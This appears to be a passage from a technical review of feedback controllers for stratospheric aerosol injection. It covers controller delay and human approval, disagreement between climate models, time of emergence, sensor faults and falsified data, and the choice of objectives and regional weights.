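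They then ran all four combinations in HadCM3L, which simulates the full atmosphere and ocean. Feedback started in 2040 under moderate emissions, without feedforward, to return the planet to its 2020 temperature. All four runs reached the target on average, but the run with high gains and decisions every two years oscillated around it. After a cold spell, the controller restored some sunlight, but the planet had become too warm by the time this took effect, so the controller dimmed the sun again. Pilots can cause the same kind of oscillation by correcting an aircraft too hard and too late. The temperature swings were larger over land than over the ocean.

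The runs continued to 2500 to give a long record of variability. The simple model predicted the amplification well in all four cases, which is good evidence that the simple analysis captures what happens in a much more complicated model. It is weaker evidence about the real climate, because MacMartin and colleagues had fitted the simple model to HadCM3L.

*Geoengineering*, a companion conference paper by the same group (MacMartin, Kravitz and Keith, 2014), measures how close a control loop is to instability by its phase margin, the extra lag it can take before it oscillates indefinitely. For the gains they examined, the margin was 53° of a 360° cycle with yearly decisions and 26° with decisions every two years, so the extra year of delay used up about half of it.

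### How chance changes the injection

The same variability shows up in the injection record. *Influence of ENSO on stratospheric sulfur dioxide injection* (Diao, Barnes and Hurrell, 2023) examined the ten ARISE-SAI runs, which differ only in their natural fluctuations. The amounts injected differed noticeably between runs, and the year-to-year variation was about 5–10% of the total.

Diao and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the year-to-year variation in injection to El Niño and La Niña, which looks too high. They got this figure by comparing two temperature maps, one for years when injection rose sharply rather than fell, and one showing the part of that pattern linked to El Niño. The direct correlation between their El Niño index and the yearly change in injection is 0.53, which would explain only about 28% of the variation. El Niño clearly matters, but other causes could account for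 much of the variation.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control Algorithm*, Connolly, Prewett and colleagues isolated the effect of particular patterns of natural variability. They ran the ARISE-SAI controller outside the climate model and gave it temperature maps they had assembled. Each map combined the expected greenhouse warming for a given year with a natural pattern, such as a moderate El Niño together with a phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation that warms northern Europe.

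| Temperature map | Injection for 2035 (Tg a year) | Injection for 2045 (Tg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse warming only | 0.43 | 1.44 |
| With El Niño and the Atlantic pattern | 0.71 | 1.56 |
| Increase | 65% | 8% |

The percentage is much larger in 2035 mainly because there is little warming above the target to offset then, so a chance warm year makes up much of the error. The increase in tonnes also differs, 0.28 against 0.12. Connolly and colleagues found that the north-south temperature error changes sign between the two dates, which probably explains part of that difference. A cooling pattern like the one after Pinatubo reduced the 2035 injection to zero and the 2045 injection by about 40%.

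These figures are not forecasts of a full run. The isolated controller did not take earlier errors into account, and Connolly and colleagues shortened its gradual start from five years to one. Both changes give a single unusual year more influence. The maps also contained no cooling from earlier injections.

Still, the public could misread such a record. If a programme had announced 0.43 Tg for its first year and the controller set 0.71 Tg, an observer might conclude that sulfur cools less than the models predicted, or that greenhouse warming had accelerated, when the only cause was a warm Pacific and a mild European winter. If La Niña followed, the extra aerosol would add to the natural cooling. The same observer might then accuse the programme of overcooling, and the next cut in injection could look like an admission of error.

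This problem would be worst in the early years, when the programme would have the shortest record. In *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, a paper from the geoengineering company Stardust Labs, Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) warn that regional variability could make a system that was working as designed appear to be failing for years or even decades. Connolly and colleagues ask whether injecting more during El Niño is acceptable. Preventing this would require separating natural from human-caused temperature changes as they happen, and they caution that current methods for doing so would add uncertainty.

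### Does slow approval justify automatic control?

Human approval adds delay, which affects the feedback loop in the same way as delay from a slow aircraft fleet. MacMartin and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the technical needs of feedback might be incompatible with a political process that takes time to earn legitimacy. A 2019 governance paper by MacMartin and colleagues gave the example of a programme that waits ten years before adjusting anything, by which time its temperature data are on average five years old. They preferred small yearly adjustments, even though some would be reactions to noise. This reasoning could easily be extended to argue for removing human approval altogether.

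Deciding every two years instead of every year adds about a year of delay and, at 20% amplification, lengthens the fastest response by 2.9 years. If the response lengthens roughly in proportion to the added delay, a panel that took one month to approve each schedule would add about three months to it, and a panel that took three months would add about nine. Nobody seems to have simulated this directly, but these increases are small for a control loop that already needs more than three years to respond.

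A programme could also make up the time lost to panel review by updating more often. Updating every six months, with two months for review, gives a total delay of about eight months, compared with twelve for a fully automatic controller that acts once a year. Delay is therefore a weak reason to remove a panel that approves changes within weeks, though it is a strong reason not to leave the decisions to a treaty conference that meets every two years.

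Diao and colleagues provide seemingly better support for fast automation. In a simplified statistical model with a three-year El Niño cycle, monthly decisions reduced the variance of global temperature by about 30%. Yearly decisions increased it, by 34% in the extreme case of a two-year cycle. But the model probably overstates the benefit of monthly decisions, because its temperature responds in direct proportion to injection, without a slow ocean or a haze that takes months to build. Diao and colleagues also caution that muting El Niño's effect on temperature could have unexpected consequences. In the ARISE-SAI runs, variance was higher with injection than without it, but ten runs were too few to determine whether the controller was responsible.

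The alternative to faster approval is a lower gain. In HadCM3L, the low-gain controller reached its target with decisions every two years and without the marked oscillation, so stability doesn't require automatic action. However, errors last longer with a lower gain. If the feedforward is wrong by 0.02 K a year, about a third of the warming rate under very high emissions, multiplying this by the response time gives a crude and probably pessimistic estimate of the lasting error. The result is about 0.07 K for a response time of 3.4 years and 0.22 K for 11 years. The larger error isn't negligible, but a programme could tolerate it.

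A low-gain controller can still fail if the delay is too long. When Diao and colleagues let their controller act only every five years, injection always lagged behind the growing greenhouse effect and failed to stop the warming. A slow panel would have to approve a schedule that keeps increasing injection between its meetings, so that only corrections have to wait for a decision.

A low-gain temperature controller also doesn't help much after a large eruption, because injection has to fall long before the yearly average temperature shows the cooling. Reflective's *Volcanic Eruptions During Deployment* calls for response strategies and rapid decision-making frameworks for this case. A response that people prepared in advance would react to the measured aerosol instead of the temperature, so it could act quickly without causing oscillations.

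In the Stardust proposal, Waxman and colleagues want operators to be able to measure and adjust the forcing within about a month, because the atmosphere's fastest responses take weeks. This is a requirement for the equipment, and it leaves open how strongly to react to temperature. The proposal also requires the forcing to fall to about 37% of its initial level within roughly a year of a halt. Reductions at that rate would be slow, since even a complete stop would remove only about 8% of the forcing in the first month.

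The best argument for an algorithm here may be that it can be limited to modest corrections. High gain combined with slow decisions produced the worst oscillation in HadCM3L, and a political body could easily combine the two by doing nothing for two years and then ordering a large change after a record heatwave. In the 2019 paper, MacMartin and colleagues worried about pressure to revise a programme's goals after every unusual weather event. A fixed rule with modest gains would guard against this if the panel normally accepted the rule's figure. The panel could still reject a schedule, but each time it substituted a larger correction of its own, it would in effect raise the gain.

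## Errors in models and measurements, and which of them feedback corrects

Even a controller with modest gains relies on a model of how the climate responds and on measurements of the climate, and both will be partly wrong. Feedback corrects some of these errors even if no one finds their cause, leaves others uncorrected, and can make a few worse.

### Three kinds of error

Feedback most easily corrects a wrong estimate of how strongly a measured variable responds. If a tonne of sulfur produces only two-thirds of the predicted cooling, the integral term eventually raises the injection to 1.5 times the predicted amount. Each correction is also a third too weak, so a five-year response time lengthens to roughly seven and a half years. If sulfur cools more than predicted, every correction is too strong and the loop moves closer to oscillation.

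For example, Henry and colleagues ran the ARISE-SAI controller with identical gains in CESM2 and UKESM1. In UKESM1 the aerosol falls out sooner, but its droplets are smaller and reflect more light per tonne, and the planet had already passed its target temperature when injection began. The controller injected about 50% more sulfur in UKESM1 than in CESM2, and UKESM1 reached its global mean target by about 2045. Several errors were acting at once, some in opposite directions, and the controller could reach the target without anyone separating them.

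An error in the pattern of the response is harder to correct. If moving haze north changed the north-south temperature difference in the opposite direction from the influence matrix's prediction, each correction would enlarge the error and the integral term would keep adding to it. Such a reversal is not a realistic worry for the global mean, because more haze cools the planet in every model. But a milder version of the problem occurred in UKESM1, where injecting at 15°N has almost the same effect on surface temperature as injecting at 30°N, so the controller gains little by choosing between them.

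Suppose, for illustration, that a million tonnes a year lowers T1 by 0.03 K at one northern site and by 0.06 K at the other. Moving one million tonnes between the sites then changes T1 by 0.03 K. If the effects are instead 0.050 K and 0.052 K, the same change requires moving 15 million tonnes, roughly a whole programme's annual total. Mathematicians call the influence matrix in the second case nearly singular.

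In UKESM1, the Arctic kept warming after 2050 and the Southern Hemisphere cooled slightly, so the T1 error grew. The controller moved more of the sulfur to 15°N. This barely changed T1, so it moved even more. The same controller had fairly well corrected a different pattern error, in the division of sulfur between the hemispheres. By 2070, 82% of the injection was in the Southern Hemisphere in CESM2 and 27% in UKESM1.

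Feedback does not correct harm in a variable that the controller does not measure. Fasullo and Richter (2023), in *Dependence of strategic solar climate intervention on background scenario and model physics*, compared the GLENS and ARISE-SAI simulations. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards through the ocean, strengthened in GLENS but weakened in ARISE-SAI, even though ARISE-SAI temperatures stayed within 0.05 K of their targets from 2050 to 2070.

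The controller responds to part of the effect. A weaker circulation brings less heat to the North Atlantic, so T1 falls and the controller injects less in the north. T1 then returns to its target even though the circulation keeps changing, so a steady temperature record is poor evidence that the circulation is steady. The controller does not measure ozone either. *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection scenario* (Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier multi-model studies disagreed substantially about how injection would affect ozone.

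### Why models disagree about where to inject

Fasullo and Richter trace the shift in injection, from 30°N and 30°S in GLENS to 15°S in ARISE-SAI, to three main causes.

One difference between the models is how clouds react to carbon dioxide before the surface has warmed. In experiments that quadrupled carbon dioxide but held sea temperatures fixed, the Northern Hemisphere absorbed more sunlight than the Southern, by 2.4 watts per square metre in CESM1, the model used for GLENS, and by 0.4 in CESM2. CESM1 therefore needs more haze in the north than CESM2. The weakening of the Atlantic circulation in CESM2 adds to this contrast because it already cools part of the north.

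The remaining cause is industrial sulfate pollution, which cools the Northern Hemisphere. In the GLENS emissions scenario, this pollution declines faster, which exposes more warming there. Fasullo and Richter conclude that an injection strategy should come with defined targets for industrial emissions. A clean-air law in Asia could change how much sulfur a controller injects into each hemisphere.

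They expect little progress on any of the three before a deployment meant to hold warming to 1.5°C. Their two models come from the same modelling centre and share much of their physics, so the comparison probably understates the uncertainty. But they point out that the models would have disagreed less if the controller had managed only the global mean.

In *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) used optimization to choose the injection latitudes for each model. The best strategy for CESM injected mostly at low latitudes, and the best one for UKESM mostly at high latitudes. The main reason was again that the models differ in their patterns of greenhouse warming, rather than in their responses to the aerosols. Brody and colleagues infer that it is very uncertain which strategy the real world would need, although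 a deployment would reduce that uncertainty.

How much feedback could help depends on which injection sites have already been built. A controller can shift sulfur between existing sites but cannot create new ones, and relocating aircraft and bases would take years. Brody and colleagues found a compromise that worked reasonably well in both models, which was to inject at 15° and 60° in both hemispheres.

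Particle growth is another source of disagreement. Reflective's *Microphysics box model intercomparison* notes that climate models typically mix the sulfur dioxide instantly through a grid cell about 100 km across, whereas an aircraft leaves a narrow, concentrated plume. For the same injection, two common ways of representing droplet sizes can give aerosol amounts that differ by up to a factor of two. Yu, Luo and Nair (2026) write that the radiative forcing per unit of sulfur "remains highly uncertain" in simulations.

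All four models in the G6-1.5K-SAI experiment simplify the droplets in the same way, representing them as a few groups with preset size distributions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the models' close agreement on the cooling per tonne may therefore partly reflect shared errors.

Errors in modelling particle growth mostly lead to errors in how strongly the climate is expected to respond to injection, which feedback can correct. But the response per tonne would also weaken as injection increases, because the droplets would grow larger. Gains that suit 2 million tonnes a year may therefore be too low at 15 million. Droplet size also affects ozone and the heating of the stratosphere, which the standard controller does not measure.

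Reflective estimates that four to eight years of small outdoor experiments would reduce the uncertainty in cooling per tonne by about 25%. Tracking the global spread of larger releases would bring the reduction to about 66%, at a cost of $270 million to $1.14 billion. A machine-learned copy of a climate model would keep the model's remaining errors and add new ones.

### Moving a strategy from one model to another

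In an early study, *Geoengineering as a design problem* (2016), Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues reported that a strategy could meet several climate objectives despite uncertainty, and that they could carry it over to other models. Whether the same is true of later strategies depends on whether researchers carry over a schedule of tonnes to inject or a rule for adjusting those amounts.

An injection schedule designed for one model works poorly in others. The table uses the averages that Lee and colleagues report for 2065–2084. Its last column gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if every model had received CESM2's injection without feedback, assuming that cooling is proportional to the amount injected.

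| Model | Cooling with feedback (°C) | Sulfur dioxide used (Tg a year) | Error with CESM2's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESM2 | 1.28 | 11.7 | None |
| E3SMv3 | 1.49 | 15.0 | 0.33°C too warm |
| MIROC-ES2H | 1.07 | 8.9 | 0.33°C too cool |
| UKESM1.1 | 1.88 | 14.5 | 0.36°C too warm |

Feedback prevented errors of about a third of a degree, more than half of the cooling from the Pinatubo eruption, but it could not correct the choice of target. The target in each model was that model's own average temperature for 2020–2039, used as a stand-in for 1.5°C of warming. That average was 0.9°C above the preindustrial level in MIROC-ES2H and 2.0°C above it in UKESM1.1.

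The rule transfers better, but the controller still missed its equator-to-pole target in UKESM1. Henry and colleagues suggest that the four injection latitudes, which earlier studies chose for CESM, may need to change for other models. The standard controller has no step for detecting unsuitable latitudes, so someone would have to notice that large shifts of sulfur were having little effect and then redesign the system.

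Tests of machine-learned strategies have so far been more limited. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) replayed one such strategy in two other climate models without adjusting it. The strategy still restored temperature and rainfall patterns better than a uniform baseline did, but the runs lasted only a year.

### How long an effect takes to show

A controller can correct an error only once it shows up in the data. Climate scientists call the point at which an effect becomes distinguishable from natural fluctuations its time of emergence. In the simplest case, an effect grows by b each year and single years scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ. The effect reaches twice the scatter after:

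t = 2σ / b

In GLENS, the global mean temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.11 K, so a drift of 0.02 K a year takes 11 years to emerge from this variability. In a region where σ is 0.5 K, the same drift takes 50 years. Combining several variables or regions can shorten these times.

In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) asked how soon the strategy in use could be identified from the climate. They used CESM2 simulations in which injection starts in 2035 and cools the planet to 1.0°C above preindustrial over ten years. They compared five strategies that aim for that temperature, with three runs of each: injection at the equator, equal injection at 15°, 30° or 60° north and south, and the multi-site design with all three temperature targets.

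Petchetti and Visioni trained a logistic-regression classifier, a simple statistical method that assigns a probability to each strategy, using yearly averages of temperature, rainfall and polar sea ice. They trained it on two of the three runs of every strategy and tested it on the third, rotating the runs. To measure how accurate it could be by chance, they shuffled the strategy labels 10,000 times. They set an accuracy threshold that only a fifth of the shuffled trials reached in any year, and defined emergence as the first of two consecutive years above it.

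| Data given to the classifier | Emergence | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Global and regional averages | 2043 | 87% |
| Regional averages only | 2045 | 80% |
| Global averages only | 2049 | 73% |
| Global temperature only | None | 40% |

Random guessing would give 20%. The three sets of data that combined all the variables took between 8 and 14 years. Easier questions can be answered sooner. Petchetti and Visioni cite a classifier by Labe and colleagues that needed about five years of land temperatures to tell perfectly whether any injection was happening, and work by Dong and colleagues that could distinguish seven uncoordinated single-latitude injections within about two years.

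The dates are approximate. Each year's accuracy was calculated from 15 test cases, so the 87% peak means 13 correct answers. Changing one setting of the classifier moved the date for the combined data to 2039 or 2049. All the runs also come from one climate model.

The result is more useful for indicating how long the consequences of different strategies take to diverge than for showing how to infer a strategy from the weather, since real monitors would have flight records and could observe the haze directly. If a review panel suspected that injecting at 30° would have served people better than injecting at 15°, it might need a decade of data before the difference was clear, even with a good model of the alternative.

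Global temperature was the least informative variable because feedback held it at the same value under every strategy. When a controller works well, its inputs lose much of the evidence that would distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. Some of that evidence remains in the injection record, which would at least show whether a programme needed more sulfur than predicted.

Local experience would be even more misleading. *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* (Keys, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) examined the ten ARISE-SAI runs and counted a place as an apparent failure if it warmed by more than 0.1°C per decade in the first ten years of injection. Global temperature was stable in every run, yet between 10% and 55% of the world's population lived in such places. In one run, 49% of the land surface warmed.

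Beijing's temperature trend varied by chance between model runs. In one run, the city warmed until injection began and then stopped warming. In another, it cooled before injection and warmed afterwards. In a third, it warmed throughout. Large areas of several continents also had at least one year in the first decade of injection that was hotter than any from 2015 to 2034.

Figures like 49% are less surprising than they sound, because if the long-term trend in a place is zero, about half of its ten-year trends will be upward by chance, and 0.1°C is a low threshold. Keys and colleagues also measured temperature rather than public opinion. Still, in the largest economies, which might well pay for a programme, there was at least a 50% chance that many people would see apparent failure.

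The standard controller would not react to Beijing's trend, because its only inputs are three global temperature numbers. This prevents it from reacting to local noise, but it also would not respond if injection were harming Beijing. A panel could consider local evidence, but for the first decade it would often be unable to distinguish harm caused by injection from natural variability. Anyone making a legal claim for damage would face the same difficulty.

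### The instruments a controller would need

The standard controller needs only surface temperatures, which weather stations, ships and buoys already measure. To find out why temperatures were off target, its operators would also need to measure the aerosol's amount, height and particle size, and the sunlight it reflects. Too little cooling could mean that the droplets were too large, that winds had carried them to the wrong latitudes, or that greenhouse warming had accelerated.

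Salawitch and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Imminent Data Desert* about the loss of two instruments on ageing satellites, the Microwave Limb Sounder and ACE-FTS. These measure water vapour, chlorine compounds and gases that trace the movement of stratospheric air. No confirmed mission will replace their daily, near-global profiles. The loss would hardly affect the temperature loop, but mainly the monitoring of ozone chemistry and circulation, where feedback provides no protection.

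According to Reflective's *Satellite Observational Infrastructure*, a successor to the Microwave Limb Sounder could be operating within three and a half years of being funded. But before any deployment, monitors would also need at least a few years of observations to establish what the undisturbed stratosphere looks like.

*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) announced Reflective's roadmap of 45 research activities in September. The roadmap allows three to eight years for new stratospheric observing systems and four to six years for a global campaign to measure stratospheric composition. It also allows 6 to 18 months to define the observational requirements, so there is no agreed specification yet for the sensors in the feedback loop.

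Another approach is to make the particles easier to measure. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing sulfate with engineered solid particles. Tagging them would let inspectors keep an auditable inventory of the layer, separate from measurements of its effect on radiation. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026), a Lawfare article by Kushnir and the same three co-authors, argues that such particles could help build the measurement tools any decision would require. Three of the four work for Stardust Labs, which develops the particles, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. The technical point is still reasonable, because ordinary sulfate released by aircraft is hard to distinguish from volcanic sulfate.

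### Eruptions, failed sensors and false data

The climate-model runs described so far gave the controller exact temperatures. There seems to be no published test of an SAI controller with faulty or falsified readings, so the estimates here come from the controller's equations. Adding a measurement error n to the earlier formula for the departure from target gives:

Te = G / (1 + GK) × (Fr + w) − GK / (1 + GK) × n

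A volcanic eruption changes the real forcing and enters through w, while a measurement error enters through n. On long timescales GK is large, so the first term shrinks and the second approaches −n. Feedback therefore suppresses a lasting disturbance to the climate but reproduces a lasting measurement error in the real temperature, with the opposite sign. If the reported global mean is 0.1 K too high, the controller cools the planet until it is 0.1 K too cold, while the reported temperature is on target.

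An eruption is still a problem because its effect is brief and the controller keeps responding after it ends. If an eruption leaves the planet 0.5 K too cold for one year and 0.25 K too cold for the next, the accumulated error falls by 0.75 K-years. With the gains from the original 2017 run, the integral term then provides about 0.1 K too little cooling after the volcanic haze has gone, so the planet becomes too warm for some years.

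The problem is worse early in a programme, when a large eruption could lead the controller to calculate a negative injection rate. The aircraft stop, but the controller keeps accumulating the error, which engineers call integrator windup. They usually prevent this by pausing the accumulation while injection is at its limit. Operators could also measure the volcanic aerosol and subtract its expected cooling from the error. Reflective's roadmap allows one to three years to develop the ability to observe eruptions at short notice.

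A simple range check would catch an absurd sensor reading, but a moderately wrong one might pass, and the integral term would then retain the error. If one year's reading is 0.3 K too high, the planet afterwards has to be too cold by a total of 0.3 K-years, such as 0.1 K for three years, before the error cancels out. Deleting the bad value from the record would avoid most of this excess cooling if someone found it soon.

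Slow drift and patchy coverage are more dangerous. If Arctic stations closed and the remaining ones were in colder places, T2 would read too low, and the controller would put less haze at high latitudes while the Arctic warmed. Losing an aerosol satellite would not affect the standard controller, but it would affect designs like Cavraro's, whose fast inner loop depends on satellite measurements of AOD.

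Someone could also exploit the same equations by falsifying the data. With the 2017 constants, reporting the global mean temperature as 0.1 K too warm would eventually increase injections by a little over 1 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. That bias is about as large as the natural year-to-year variation, so no single year would look suspicious. A false north-south temperature difference could do more damage by shifting the tropical rain belt.

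A cap on how much injection can change each year would limit the effect of a sudden false reading, but someone who falsified data gradually could stay below the cap. Comparing temperature records from independent institutions is a better defence, as is checking whether the measured haze and reflected sunlight match the reported temperature. Software could do much of this comparison, but people would still have to decide which record to trust when two national agencies disagreed. A panel that received only the controller's own inputs would have no basis for that decision. The University of Graz talk abstract *International Monitoring of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* calls for a transparent and trustworthy international monitoring system, and describes it as a potential "no-regrets" policy, worth having even if nobody ever deployed SAI.

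## Choosing an objective when regions want different climates

People have to decide what climate a controller should aim for, because better models and instruments would not settle that question. In *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues declined to judge which objectives matter most. They still needed objectives to run the controller, so they chose to hold three temperature measures at their 2020 levels. Each part of such a choice, including the measures and the reference year, favours some places over others.

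A firm limit on global temperature still leaves much of the objective open. In *Geoengineering as a design problem*, Kravitz and colleagues imagine a programme that keeps warming below 2°C and could also try to preserve the 2020 pattern of temperatures across the globe, or to halve the rate of warming in the Arctic. Using 2020 as the baseline means accepting all the warming before then, including whatever harm it had already done. An objective based only on temperatures also gives no weight to a failed monsoon.

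The objective also needs weights for different places. Weighting by area gives Antarctica about four times as much weight as India, while weighting by population gives Antarctica almost none. Weighting by income gives the most influence to the places that can best afford to adapt.

### Two regions and one setting

Suppose a programme can choose only the total amount of cooling, c. Region A does best with 1.0 unit of cooling and region B with 0.6, and each loses by the square of its distance from its best level. With weights wA and wB that add up to 1, the algorithm minimises:

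Total loss = wA (c − 1.0)² + wB (c − 0.6)²

The minimum is at c = 1.0 wA + 0.6 wB, the weighted average of the two preferences. Suppose also that the regions have equal areas, B has 80% of the people, and A has 80% of the income.

| Rule | Cooling | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Weights by area (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weights by population (0.2 and 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
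| Weights by income (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Stop when one more increment would harm either region | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 |

Both regions do better under any of these rules than with no programme, so they would be arguing about how to share a benefit. An algorithm could follow any of the rules exactly, but climate data could not show which one is right.

If one unit is 1°C, the area and population rules differ by 0.12°C, about the same as the natural year-to-year variation in global temperature in GLENS. People in region B could not tell from one year's temperature which weights the programme was using, so they would have to see the objective to find out.

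The last rule depends on what counts as harm. It compares each increment of cooling with the one before, so it stops at 0.6, where B starts to lose. If harm instead means ending up worse off than with no programme, B is not harmed until cooling passes 1.2, and A could have its full 1.0. Two treaties that both prohibit harm to any region could therefore lead to very different amounts of cooling.

Squaring the losses is another choice. If losses grew in direct proportion to distance, equal weights would make every level from 0.6 to 1.0 equally good, and the population weights would select B's preferred level. Squaring also assigns the same loss to a degree too cold as to a degree too warm, which may be wrong for wheat farmers or ice sheets.

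### Early studies of regional differences

Ban-Weiss and Caldeira (2010), in *Geoengineering as an optimization problem*, doubled carbon dioxide in a climate model with a simplified ocean and ran it with five different patterns of haze, each containing 10 million tonnes of sulfate. They then combined the results to find the haze that would best restore the original temperature over land and, separately, the haze that would best restore precipitation minus evaporation, which is roughly the water left to run off the land.

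A uniform haze designed for temperature removed 90% of the temperature change, measured as a root-mean-square difference across latitudes, and 67% of the change in water. A haze that thickened towards the poles removed 94% of the temperature change but 51% of the water change. A haze designed for water used less aerosol and removed 74% of the water change and at least 85% of the temperature change.

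Even with the haze designed for water, water changed more at some latitudes, such as those around 15°N, than under doubled carbon dioxide alone. Averaging over latitude bands also hid some of the damage, because wetter and drier places at the same latitude cancelled out. When Ban-Weiss and Caldeira compared individual grid cells instead, the 74% for the uniform version of this haze fell to 64%. They called their two goals "somewhat arbitrary" and raised the question of who would choose such goals in the real world.

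Katharine Ricke and colleagues studied regional differences the same year. According to Skeptical Science's *Three new studies illustrate significant risks and complications with geoengineering climate*, nobody had proposed a technology that could bring the best temperature and rainfall response for India closer to the best one for China. Later studies added a choice of injection latitudes, but this would probably do little for these two countries, because winds carry the haze around the globe and India and China share many latitudes.

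In 2012, Moreno-Cruz, Ricke and Keith used a simple model in which a region's climate changes in proportion to the amount of cooling. If damage also grows with the square of the remaining change, each region has a single best level of cooling, as A and B do. In 2013, MacMartin and colleagues varied the dimming of sunlight by latitude and season in a climate model. Kravitz and colleagues report that this greatly widened the range of climates that dimming could produce.

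The same paper gives a real counterpart to the two-region example, with the tropics in B's position and the poles in A's. Uniform dimming that restores the global mean temperature leaves the tropics too cold and the poles too warm. A programme could dim the sun less to keep any large region from becoming too cold, or more to eliminate the remaining warming everywhere.

### Controlling rainfall and sea ice

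The standard controller uses temperatures partly as stand-ins for other outcomes, such as the position of the tropical rain belt. *Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives* (Lee, MacMartin and colleagues, 2020) tests a controller that targets those outcomes directly. It uses the same model, emissions and four injection sites as GLENS, and adds three objectives to T0, T1 and T2: global mean rainfall, the average latitude of tropical rainfall and the extent of Arctic sea ice in September.

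They approximated each goal by a linear equation in the three haze patterns:

α ℓ0 + β ℓ1 + γ ℓ2 = δ

Here δ is the correction needed per degree of global warming, and α, β and γ are the sensitivities to each pattern. Each equation is a plane on a three-dimensional graph of ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and a programme can meet two goals at once only where their planes cross.

Restoring global temperature takes an ℓ0 of about 0.15 per degree of warming, while restoring global rainfall takes about 0.10. Both depend almost entirely on ℓ0, so no haze from the four sites can restore both. The rain belt's position depends almost entirely on ℓ1, so a controller can restore it along with either global temperature or global rainfall. T1 is an imperfect proxy for that position. By meeting its T1 target, the GLENS controller overcorrected the rain belt's shift by about 50%.

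Lee and colleagues then ran two new controllers from 2060 to 2095. The first targeted global temperature, the rain belt and sea ice, and the second replaced global temperature with global rainfall. The table gives averages for 2075–2095, where 100% means that the measure returned to its 2010–2030 average. Asterisks mark each controller's targets.

| Measure | First controller | Second controller |
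|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 97%* | 71% |
| Global rainfall | 148% | Within 1% of target* |
| Tropical rain belt | 99%* | Within 5% of target* |
| September Arctic sea ice | 108%* | 81%* |
| T1 | 98% | 68% |
| T2 | 68% | 65% |

The conflict between temperature and rainfall was large. The first controller removed about one and a half times the extra rain that warming would have brought, leaving the planet drier than in the reference period. The second got global rainfall right but left about 1.2°C of the 4.05°C of warming in place.

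Both controllers met their sea-ice goal less well than their other two goals. The first produced too much ice even after it stopped thickening the haze towards the poles, and the second could not thicken it enough. The percentages for ice also depend on a choice of scale. Without injection, the September ice disappears by about 2040, so Lee and colleagues extrapolated to negative ice areas to represent the growing effort needed to bring it back.

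Changing the controllers' goals also changed regional rainfall. Northern India became drier in GLENS but wetter under both new controllers, while the Amazon dried even more under both than in GLENS. GLENS had 20 runs and the new strategies had far fewer, so the regional differences are less certain than the global ones. Still, they suggest that India and Brazil could disagree on seemingly technical choices, such as whether to control T1 or the rain belt.

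Lee and colleagues did not give the strategies an overall score because that would require weighting the different goals, a judgement they considered "inherently subjective".

### How much optimization gains

Lee and colleagues suggested that more injection latitudes might resolve some of these conflicts. Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, examined seven: the equator, and 15°, 30° and 60° in each hemisphere. They took existing CESM2 simulations with moderate emissions and assumed that the effects of different injections simply add up. For any climate variable y, the change that remains after injection has cancelled ΔT of global warming is then:

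Δy = ΔT × Σ xk (α + μk)

Here α is the effect of one degree of greenhouse warming on y, μk is the effect of one degree of cooling by strategy k, and xk is that strategy's share of the cooling. An optimizer chooses the shares that minimise a weighted sum of the squared changes, with no negative injection at any latitude.

Even the simple strategies show the trade-offs. The table adds their published values of α and μ to show what remains after each strategy cancels 1°C of warming.

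| Strategy | Global rainfall (mm a day) | T2 (°C) | September Arctic ice (million km²) | Sulfur dioxide (Tg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equator | −0.022 | +0.014 | +0.5 | 17.4 |
| 15°N and 15°S | −0.014 | −0.010 | +0.3 | 12.6 |
| 30°N and 30°S | −0.007 | −0.050 | +0.4 | 10.9 |
| 60°N and 60°S | 0.000 | −0.151 | +1.5 | 16.4 |
| Four-site controller | −0.014 | −0.012 | −0.1 | 11.8 |

Injecting at 60° restores global temperature and rainfall together, which injecting at the four sites could not do. But it does so by overcooling the poles and undercooling the tropics, where most rain falls. Brody and colleagues found that no combination of the seven latitudes could meet both of these goals along with any other goal they considered.

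The extra injection latitudes help more if the programme drops its global rainfall target. In the study's calculations, one combination brought T0, T1, T2, the rain belt and Arctic sea ice close enough to their targets that the remaining errors were smaller than the uncertainty from natural variability. Nobody ran that combination in the climate model for the study.

Global averages can look good while individual regions do badly, so Brody and colleagues also minimised changes in every grid cell:

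J = γ × (mean squared temperature change) + (1 − γ) × (mean squared rainfall change)

The weight γ sets how much the objective counts temperature relative to rainfall, from only rainfall at 0 to only temperature at 1. The best strategies for the values in between form a Pareto front, along which a programme can improve one measure only by worsening the other. The choice of γ is political, but once someone has made it, finding the best strategy is a routine calculation.

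For temperature, optimization gained little. The four-site controller was already close to the front, and the error from assuming that effects add up was about half as large as the predicted improvement. Natural variability between runs was of similar size. Brody and colleagues could find a better strategy for each of their three runs afterward, but nobody could know in advance which natural fluctuations the real climate would produce.

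Rainfall offered more room for improvement. A strategy near the middle of the front kept temperatures about as close to their reference values as the four-site controller did, and its improvement in rainfall was probably detectable at about 1°C of cooling or more. A real programme would probably cool by much less than that in its first few decades, so the benefit would be smaller and harder to detect against the same natural variability.

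Repeating the analysis for land only, with precipitation minus evaporation instead of rainfall, led to similar conclusions. For much of that front, the method's error was larger than the gain over the four-site controller. All these results come from one climate model, CESM2.

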